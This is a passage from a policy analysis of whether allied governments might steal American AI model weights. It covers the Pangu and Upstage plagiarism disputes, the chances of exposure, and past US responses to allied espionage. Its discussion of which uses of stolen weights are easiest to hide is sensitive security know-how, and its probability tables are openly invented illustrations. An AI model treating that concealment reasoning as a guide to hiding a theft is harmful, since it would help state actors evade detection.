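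The accusers also found a notice in Huawei's code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025). This is weaker evidence, because a developer can reuse the open-source code around a model without copying the model itself. Huawei's research lab replied the next day that its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked all open-source components. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

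In South Korea, a similar accusation collapsed in three days. The government was sponsoring five teams to build national models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, who runs the start-up Psionic AI, claimed that one of the teams, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the signals inside a model, and found them 96.8 per cent similar in some sections.

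Upstage answered that these numbers would look alike in almost any two models. A short calculation shows why it had a point. LayerNorm parameters usually start at 1 and often stay fairly close to it. Ko's measure, cosine similarity, gives a high score to any two lists of numbers that are all positive and of similar size. If two unrelated lists both have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of s, the expected score is about

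**1 ÷ (1 + s²)**

With s = 0.18, this comes to 0.969. Two unrelated lists could therefore score as highly as Ko's two models. The measure used against Pangu does not have this particular fault, because a correlation measures only how the numbers vary around their average.

Upstage also disclosed its training records at a public session on 2 January, broadcast live on YouTube. KoreaTechDesk reports that these included logs, experimental data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. According to Digital Today, Upstage admitted reusing some open-source code for running the model and corrected the licence wording. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko apologised the next day and said he had gone public before checking further.

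Anyone could download the models that Huawei and Upstage allegedly copied, so neither dispute involved espionage. But both show how quickly a published model attracts scrutiny. The Pangu accusation came from people with no official role, and Upstage had to produce its training history within a day. A national champion that published a stolen model would have no genuine training history to show. If the original was a closed American model, its developer could still compare the weights, though outsiders could not.

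### Defectors, leaks and archives

A theft that stays secret for the first few months can still come out years later, because people remember what they did and organisations keep records. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave France thousands of documents about the Soviet programme to steal Western technology. A former head of the DGSE talked on television about French industrial espionage. East Germany's spy service kept such detailed records of its informants' work that economists could later measure the value of the stolen secrets.

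A company's employees could also expose a theft. Days after the accusation against Pangu, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on the model posted an account alleging that colleagues had copied other developers' work. The account remains unverified, but a company that used stolen weights would have many employees who could reveal it.

Secrets can also last a long time. From 1970 the CIA and Germany's BND secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments, including some allies of the US and Germany. Journalists confirmed the arrangement only in 2020, with the help of an internal CIA history. If the theft of a model stayed secret that long, the model would be worthless by the time the theft was exposed, and the ministers who approved it would have left office. They may care much less about exposure decades later than about exposure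 next month.

### Which uses are easy to hide

A rough calculation can combine these risks. Let d be the chance that the developer discovers the theft and a the chance that investigators then identify the right state. Let u be the chance that somebody recognises the model in use and traces it to the state, and y the chance of a revealing leak in any one year. If the risks are independent, the chance of exposure within n years is

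**q = 1 − (1 − d × a) × (1 − u) × (1 − y)ⁿ**

The figures below are invented. In each row, d is 0.4, a is 0.5 and n is 20 years. Leaks are more likely in the two commercial cases because more people would know about the theft.

| Use of the stolen weights | u | y | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret copy on a classified network | 0 | 0.01 | 35% |
| A model that a national champion rents out | 0.6 | 0.03 | 83% |
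| A model that the champion publishes | 0.95 | 0.03 | 98% |

For the secret copy, the chance of exposure in the first two years is only 22 per cent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the theft itself rather than from later use of the model, provided that few people know where the model came from.

Using a stolen model to summarise intercepted messages or search for software flaws is therefore easy to hide. Briefing negotiators from a developer's stolen plans is also easy to hide, as is using a stolen research method, although the engineers who use the method may talk. Using the model to write propaganda is riskier, because its text reaches the public. Renting the model to hospitals, banks and foreign customers would be very hard to hide for long, and publishing its weights would be even harder to hide. Fear of exposure should therefore deter an ally more from building an industry on stolen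 weights than from letting its intelligence service keep a copy.

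## What exposure would cost an ally

An allied government considering stealing a model has to guess how Washington would respond if it found out. The United States could take a great deal away from any ally, but in past spying disputes between allies, the guilty state has usually faced only light consequences.

### What Washington could withdraw

Shared intelligence is the quickest thing to cut off. In March 2025, days after President Trump quarrelled with Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House, the United States stopped giving Ukraine intelligence for about a week. It also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through a US government programme. The pause shocked NATO allies, according to the Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026). Ukraine has no defence treaty with the United States, and the quarrel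 had nothing to do with spying. But if the United States would withhold intelligence from a country at war over a political disagreement, it could do the same to an ally that had stolen from OpenAI.

People could die if an ally lost access to U.S. intelligence. The Cipher Brief's *Why the U.S. Cannot Afford to Lose Intelligence Partners* gives two examples from 2025. The CIA said it had helped Germany foil a Russian plot to kill the head of an arms manufacturer, and had given Austria the intelligence to disrupt a plan allegedly inspired by Islamic State. But allies also supply intelligence to the United States. The Atlantic Council article argues that the United States cannot form a complete picture of the world on its own, so it would lose something by cutting off a useful partner.

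Military support is harder to replace. The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure*, a commentary from July 2026, describes Europe as still dependent on America for missile-warning satellites, aerial refuelling, heavy transport and nuclear deterrence. Washington has withdrawn military support from allies before. After New Zealand refused to admit an American warship in 1985, the United States reduced intelligence sharing, stopped joint exercises and suspended its treaty obligations, and some restrictions lasted more than twenty years. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying a Russian air-defence system.

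The best AI processors are American designs, and the Commerce Department can require a licence to export them. An ally under embargo would keep the processors it already had, so the damage would build up slowly. But the embargo would stop a project like the EU's gigafactories.

An ally could lose cloud services even without an order from Washington. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after reports that Israel's signals-intelligence agency had used Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. A company that did this over a customer's treatment of other people would be unlikely to be more lenient with a customer that had stolen from it.

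Trusted status for AI models would probably be the easiest to withdraw, because it is mostly discretionary and nobody would have to announce the change. A developer could stop sending models to the ally's testing institute, or an American official could leave the ally's cyber agency off the next list of approved users. But this threat works only on allies that have such access, and most don't have access to the restricted models.

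### How much Britain and France have to lose

Britain and France both have nuclear weapons and capable intelligence services. Britain has built both around cooperation with the United States, while France has spent decades trying to avoid doing the same.

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Routinely pools intercepted communications with the NSA | Has its own spy satellites and interception, and shares more selectively |
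| Nuclear weapons | Builds its own warheads but draws its missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy | Builds its own warheads and missiles |
| AI processors | Depends on American designs | Depends on American designs |
| Cloud and software | Intelligence agencies reportedly keep classified material on Amazon's cloud | Domestic intelligence service uses software from the American company Palantir |
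| Access to AI models | Its institute has tested some American models before release | No known equivalent |

Britain could not replace most of this American support within several years at any price. The US Navy services Britain's submarine-launched missiles in Georgia, and GCHQ would lose a large part of what it reads if the NSA stopped sharing. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, seems to consider this dependence a problem. Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026) reports that since taking over she has been travelling in search of partnerships that would limit Britain's dependence on American data.

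France would lose less than Britain because it has its own nuclear deterrent and makes its own fighter aircraft, although its aircraft carrier uses American catapults and radar planes. This may help explain why the French service recruited spies inside IBM while the British one, as far as anyone knows, did nothing similar.

France's independence from the United States is mostly military. The AI campus it is building with NVIDIA needs American processors as much as any British data centre does. If Washington restricted chip exports to punish France for stealing AI, France's missiles and satellites would not make up for the loss.

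### Criminal charges and sanctions

The people and companies involved also risk prosecution under American law. The Economic Espionage Act covers theft for the benefit of "any foreign government, foreign instrumentality, or foreign agent" (U.S. Code, *Economic espionage*, 2021). It applies to anyone who copies or downloads a trade secret, or receives one knowing that it is stolen, and to anyone who attempts or conspires to do so. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

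An organisation can face a far larger fine, up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs it avoided. If a national champion received a model that would have cost it $1 billion to develop, the maximum fine would be at least $3 billion.

Prosecutors first brought charges under this section in 2001, and they named an ally's research institute as the beneficiary. They accused Takashi Okamoto, a Japanese researcher at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, of stealing genetic material for Alzheimer's research and taking it to his new employer, the Japanese institute RIKEN. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, in its announcement *First Foreign Economic Espionage Indictment* (2001), called RIKEN "an instrumentality of the government of Japan", which supplied more than 94 per cent of its operating funds. According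 to the indictment, Okamoto and a friend in Kansas filled vials with tap water to hand over if the clinic came looking for its samples.

An FBI agent wrote in an affidavit that he suspected RIKEN itself of taking part, based on emails between Okamoto and its researchers (The Japan Times, *FBI links Riken to economic espionage*, 2001). But RIKEN is a research institute, not an intelligence service, and there was no sign that Japanese spies were involved.

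The case against Okamoto failed because Japan would not hand him over. In March 2004 the Tokyo High Court rejected the claim that he had meant to benefit RIKEN. Japan had never before refused an American extradition request, according to The Japan Times' *Court rejects scientist's extradition*. The Japan Times' *U.S. regrets Japan's refusal to extradite accused spy* (2004) reported that the Justice Department expressed regret and kept its arrest warrant in force, but that an American official conceded such a case was "pretty much over". Okamoto went back to work in Hokkaido.

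In a later case, Elliot Doxer, a finance employee at the internet company Akamai, offered his help to the Israeli consulate in Boston in 2006. An FBI agent then posed as an Israeli intelligence officer, and Doxer visited a hidden drop site at least 62 times to exchange messages and leave customer lists, contracts and details of the company's security. Israel cooperated with the investigation, and prosecutors did not accuse it of anything, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brookline Man Pleads Guilty to Foreign Economic Espionage* (2011). Prosecutors appear never to have used the act against a real officer or agent of an allied service.

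The other law is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which lets the president sanction foreigners who commit or benefit from significant theft of trade secrets. The sanctions can include freezing their American assets and denying them export licences, which would be ruinous for an AI company that needed American chips. But the president can waive the sanctions if he decides it is in the national interest, so a theft by a valued ally could go unsanctioned.

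The State Department first used this law on 24 February 2026, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The targets were a Russian broker of hacking tools, his company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Peter Williams, an Australian working for an American defence contractor, had stolen eight methods of exploiting software flaws for which no fix existed, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). Australia is a US ally but had nothing to do with the theft, so the case does not show how Washington would treat an ally that was responsible for one.

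Legal penalties would do little to deter an intelligence officer who stays at home or works under diplomatic cover. France and Germany generally do not extradite their own citizens to the United States, and an officer with diplomatic immunity can only be expelled. An engineer recruited inside a developer has no such protection, and neither does a company with American customers. In 2015 the South Korean company Kolon agreed to pay $360 million for conspiring to steal DuPont's methods for making Kevlar, the fibre used in body armour. No government had directed that theft, but the penalty gives a national champion good reason to refuse secrets stolen by its government.

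### The rows of 1995 and 2013

In February 1995, France accused five Americans of economic espionage and asked for their "very rapid" departure, according to an Associated Press report in The Roanoke Times (1995). Four of them were diplomats. The White House would not say whether they would leave and suggested that France had publicised the affair because of its presidential election. The State Department called the charges unwarranted and said the diplomats would serve out their postings, according to The Independent's *US accuses Pasqua of lying over spy leak*.

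France did not threaten to end military cooperation or impose trade penalties. Newspapers soon dropped the story, but the harm to the CIA lasted longer. By October, American officials were admitting that the affair had severely hampered the agency, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Downplayed by CIA, Paris Incident Has Wide Impact* (1995). The alliance was unharmed. French and American aircraft bombed Bosnian Serb forces together that summer, and in December France announced that it would rejoin NATO's Military Committee, which it had left in 1966.

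The second dispute began in October 2013, when Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, telephoned President Obama about evidence that the NSA had targeted her mobile phone. She said publicly that spying among friends was unacceptable. Her government summoned the American ambassador and sought an agreement that the two countries would not spy on each other. The European Parliament called for suspending a deal that gave the United States data on bank transfers.

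These demands achieved little. Washington refused the no-spying agreement, and the transfers of bank data continued. Obama promised in January 2014 not to monitor the leaders of close allies unless there was a compelling national-security reason. Germany's toughest response came that July, when the government told the CIA's station chief to leave after investigators identified two more suspected American spies, one in the BND and one in the defence ministry. In June 2015 the federal prosecutor dropped his investigation of the phone tapping for lack of evidence.

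The Merkel affair lasted about twenty months, during which the United States lost a station chief and some German goodwill and made a partial promise. Both disputes suggest that exposure is survivable. But the United States was the offender in both, and neither France nor Germany was in a position to punish it severely. An ally caught stealing from OpenAI would be the weaker party, so it could not expect to escape as easily as the United States did.

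### When the United States was the victim

Washington was nevertheless fairly mild with the French. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that it had "repeatedly, but quietly" asked them to stop bugging airliners and searching the hotel rooms of American executives. The CIA's operation in Paris was partly meant to check whether they had stopped. According to The Independent, Washington encouraged the two French officials in the Bell affair to leave. The Independent also reported a belief that some 20 countries, including Japan, Germany, Italy and Israel, were carrying out economic espionage in the United States. If American agencies believed this, they tolerated a great deal of economic espionage.

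Israel did something much worse and still faced few consequences. Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence analyst, passed Israel a huge quantity of secret documents before his arrest in 1985. He worked for an Israeli unit whose main job was acquiring technology. Israel apologised and disbanded the unit, and Pollard served thirty years in prison. American prosecutors charged Aviem Sella, the Israeli air force officer who had recruited Pollard, but Israel never extradited Sella, and Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

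Israel faced almost no consequences for employing Pollard as a spy. American aid continued throughout, and in 1987, the year a judge sentenced him to life in prison, the United States named Israel a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes it easier to buy American weapons and take part in military research.

Turkey and New Zealand suffered far more for policies they had announced openly than allies have for spying. Punishment could still have changed those policies, since Turkey could have got rid of its Russian missiles and New Zealand could have admitted the ship. A government that catches an ally spying usually has little to gain from a long quarrel, because the secret has already gone and the ally can promise to stop without much embarrassment at home.

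These cases are few, and the United States may have punished some allies more severely in secret, for example by withholding certain intelligence for years. But the public record offers little support for the claim that spying on the United States endangers the whole alliance.

### Whether Washington would treat a stolen model differently

The June 2026 directive showed that Washington now treats frontier models as a security asset. Woodward and Rogoyski also point to an executive order that month, which set up a standing process for the government to review such models before release. A theft from a developer would therefore offend the White House as well as the company, whereas a French spy at IBM in the 1980s mainly harmed IBM.

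The Turkish case may be the better guide if the ally takes the weights. Washington expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme largely because it feared that Russia would use its radars and technicians there to learn how to detect the aircraft. American officials could similarly fear that China would steal the model from the ally, whose computers might be less well guarded than the developer's. The copy would also be a continuing problem, unlike a stolen report. Washington could demand that the ally destroy it and keep up the pressure until inspectors were satisfied, although nobody could prove that no other copy existed.

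Even so, the documents Pollard passed to Israel were also a security asset, and their theft did not lead to a break between the two countries. If the theft of a model were exposed a year later, Washington might be considering a serious breach with an ally over a model weaker than one anybody could download by then.

Punishing an ally would also harm the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that "coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it", drawing on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on how a state at the centre of a global network can cut others off from it or watch what passes through it. An ally cut off from American chips or models would look for other suppliers, and its neighbours would wonder whether they were next. Washington would also have to consider what the ally supplies in return, such as the chipmaking machines that only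 the Netherlands can provide.

The most likely response to a theft of weights is therefore somewhere between the quiet expulsions of 1993 and the treatment of Turkey. Washington would probably restrict the ally's access to AI and some intelligence, demand the copy back, and leave the defence treaty alone. A service that had only read a developer's mail could expect a response closer to the 1993 expulsions.

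### How the strains of 2025 and 2026 change the calculation

Several allied services have begun to withhold intelligence from the United States. Britain has the most to lose of any ally from doing this, but in the autumn of 2025 it suspended some intelligence sharing about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it believed that American attacks on them broke international law. WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* (2025) reported that the attacks had killed 83 people so far.

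In April 2025 the two Dutch intelligence services had not reduced their cooperation with the United States, despite worries among former officials, according to DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025). By October the heads of both services were saying publicly that they shared less with the US and decided case by case what to share. They were also exchanging more intelligence, including raw data, with a group of European services that includes Britain, Germany, France and Poland, according to DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025).

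The Danish Defence Intelligence Service published the strongest warning about the United States. Its *Intelligence Outlook 2025* said that the United States was using its economic and technological strength against allies too, and no longer ruled out military force "even against allies". Trump had repeatedly threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. The outlook's main conclusions still describe Russia and China as threats in much stronger terms, and refer to the United States as the guarantor of European security, though an uncertain one. The Contrarian therefore overstates the Danish position when it says that the Danes designated the United States a national security threat alongside China and Russia.

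This suggests that allies are preparing to need the United States less, but it is not evidence that they have started spying on American companies. The summary of the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a trend towards greater autonomy. But cooperation continues. In the summer of 2026 the CIA was still warning European allies that Russia might attack NATO countries on a limited scale, and the NATO summit in Ankara renewed the commitment to collective defence, according to The Contrarian.

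Strained relations can make an ally either bolder or more careful. Let S be the value of American support to the ally, r the chance that Washington will withdraw that support whatever the ally does, and e the chance that exposure would make Washington withdraw support it would otherwise have kept. The expected loss from exposure is then

**L = S × (1 − r) × e**

In the first illustration, theft was worthwhile as long as L was below 12.5. The numbers here are invented too.

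| The ally's position | S | r | e | L | Does theft pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations are good | 50 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | No |
| It expects to lose support anyway | 50 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.5 | Yes |
| It also thinks a scandal could tip the balance | 50 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15 | No |
| It has the same fear but depends less on America | 30 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 9 | Yes |

An ally that has given up on Washington has little to lose from exposure, but few have. A government that fears abandonment will try hard not to provide an excuse for it. A president who already complains about allies could use the theft of an American model to justify something he wanted to do anyway, such as withdrawing troops. For Poland or Estonia, which border Russia, that risk should outweigh anything a stolen model could do for them.

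Israel's position is unusual because the intelligence bill for 2027, which The Contrarian expected Congress to pass, would require the United States to share intelligence with it. If the bill becomes law, an administration that wanted to punish Israel for a theft would find it much harder to cut off intelligence sharing, one of its quickest penalties.

For most of the other allies, the effect of the strains will probably change over time. Britain can look for new intelligence partners now, but it will need American missiles for decades, and Europe cannot quickly build its own early-warning satellites. For the next few years, these countries will worry about losing American support they cannot do without, which should make them cautious. If they replace that support in the 2030s, they will fear exposure less.
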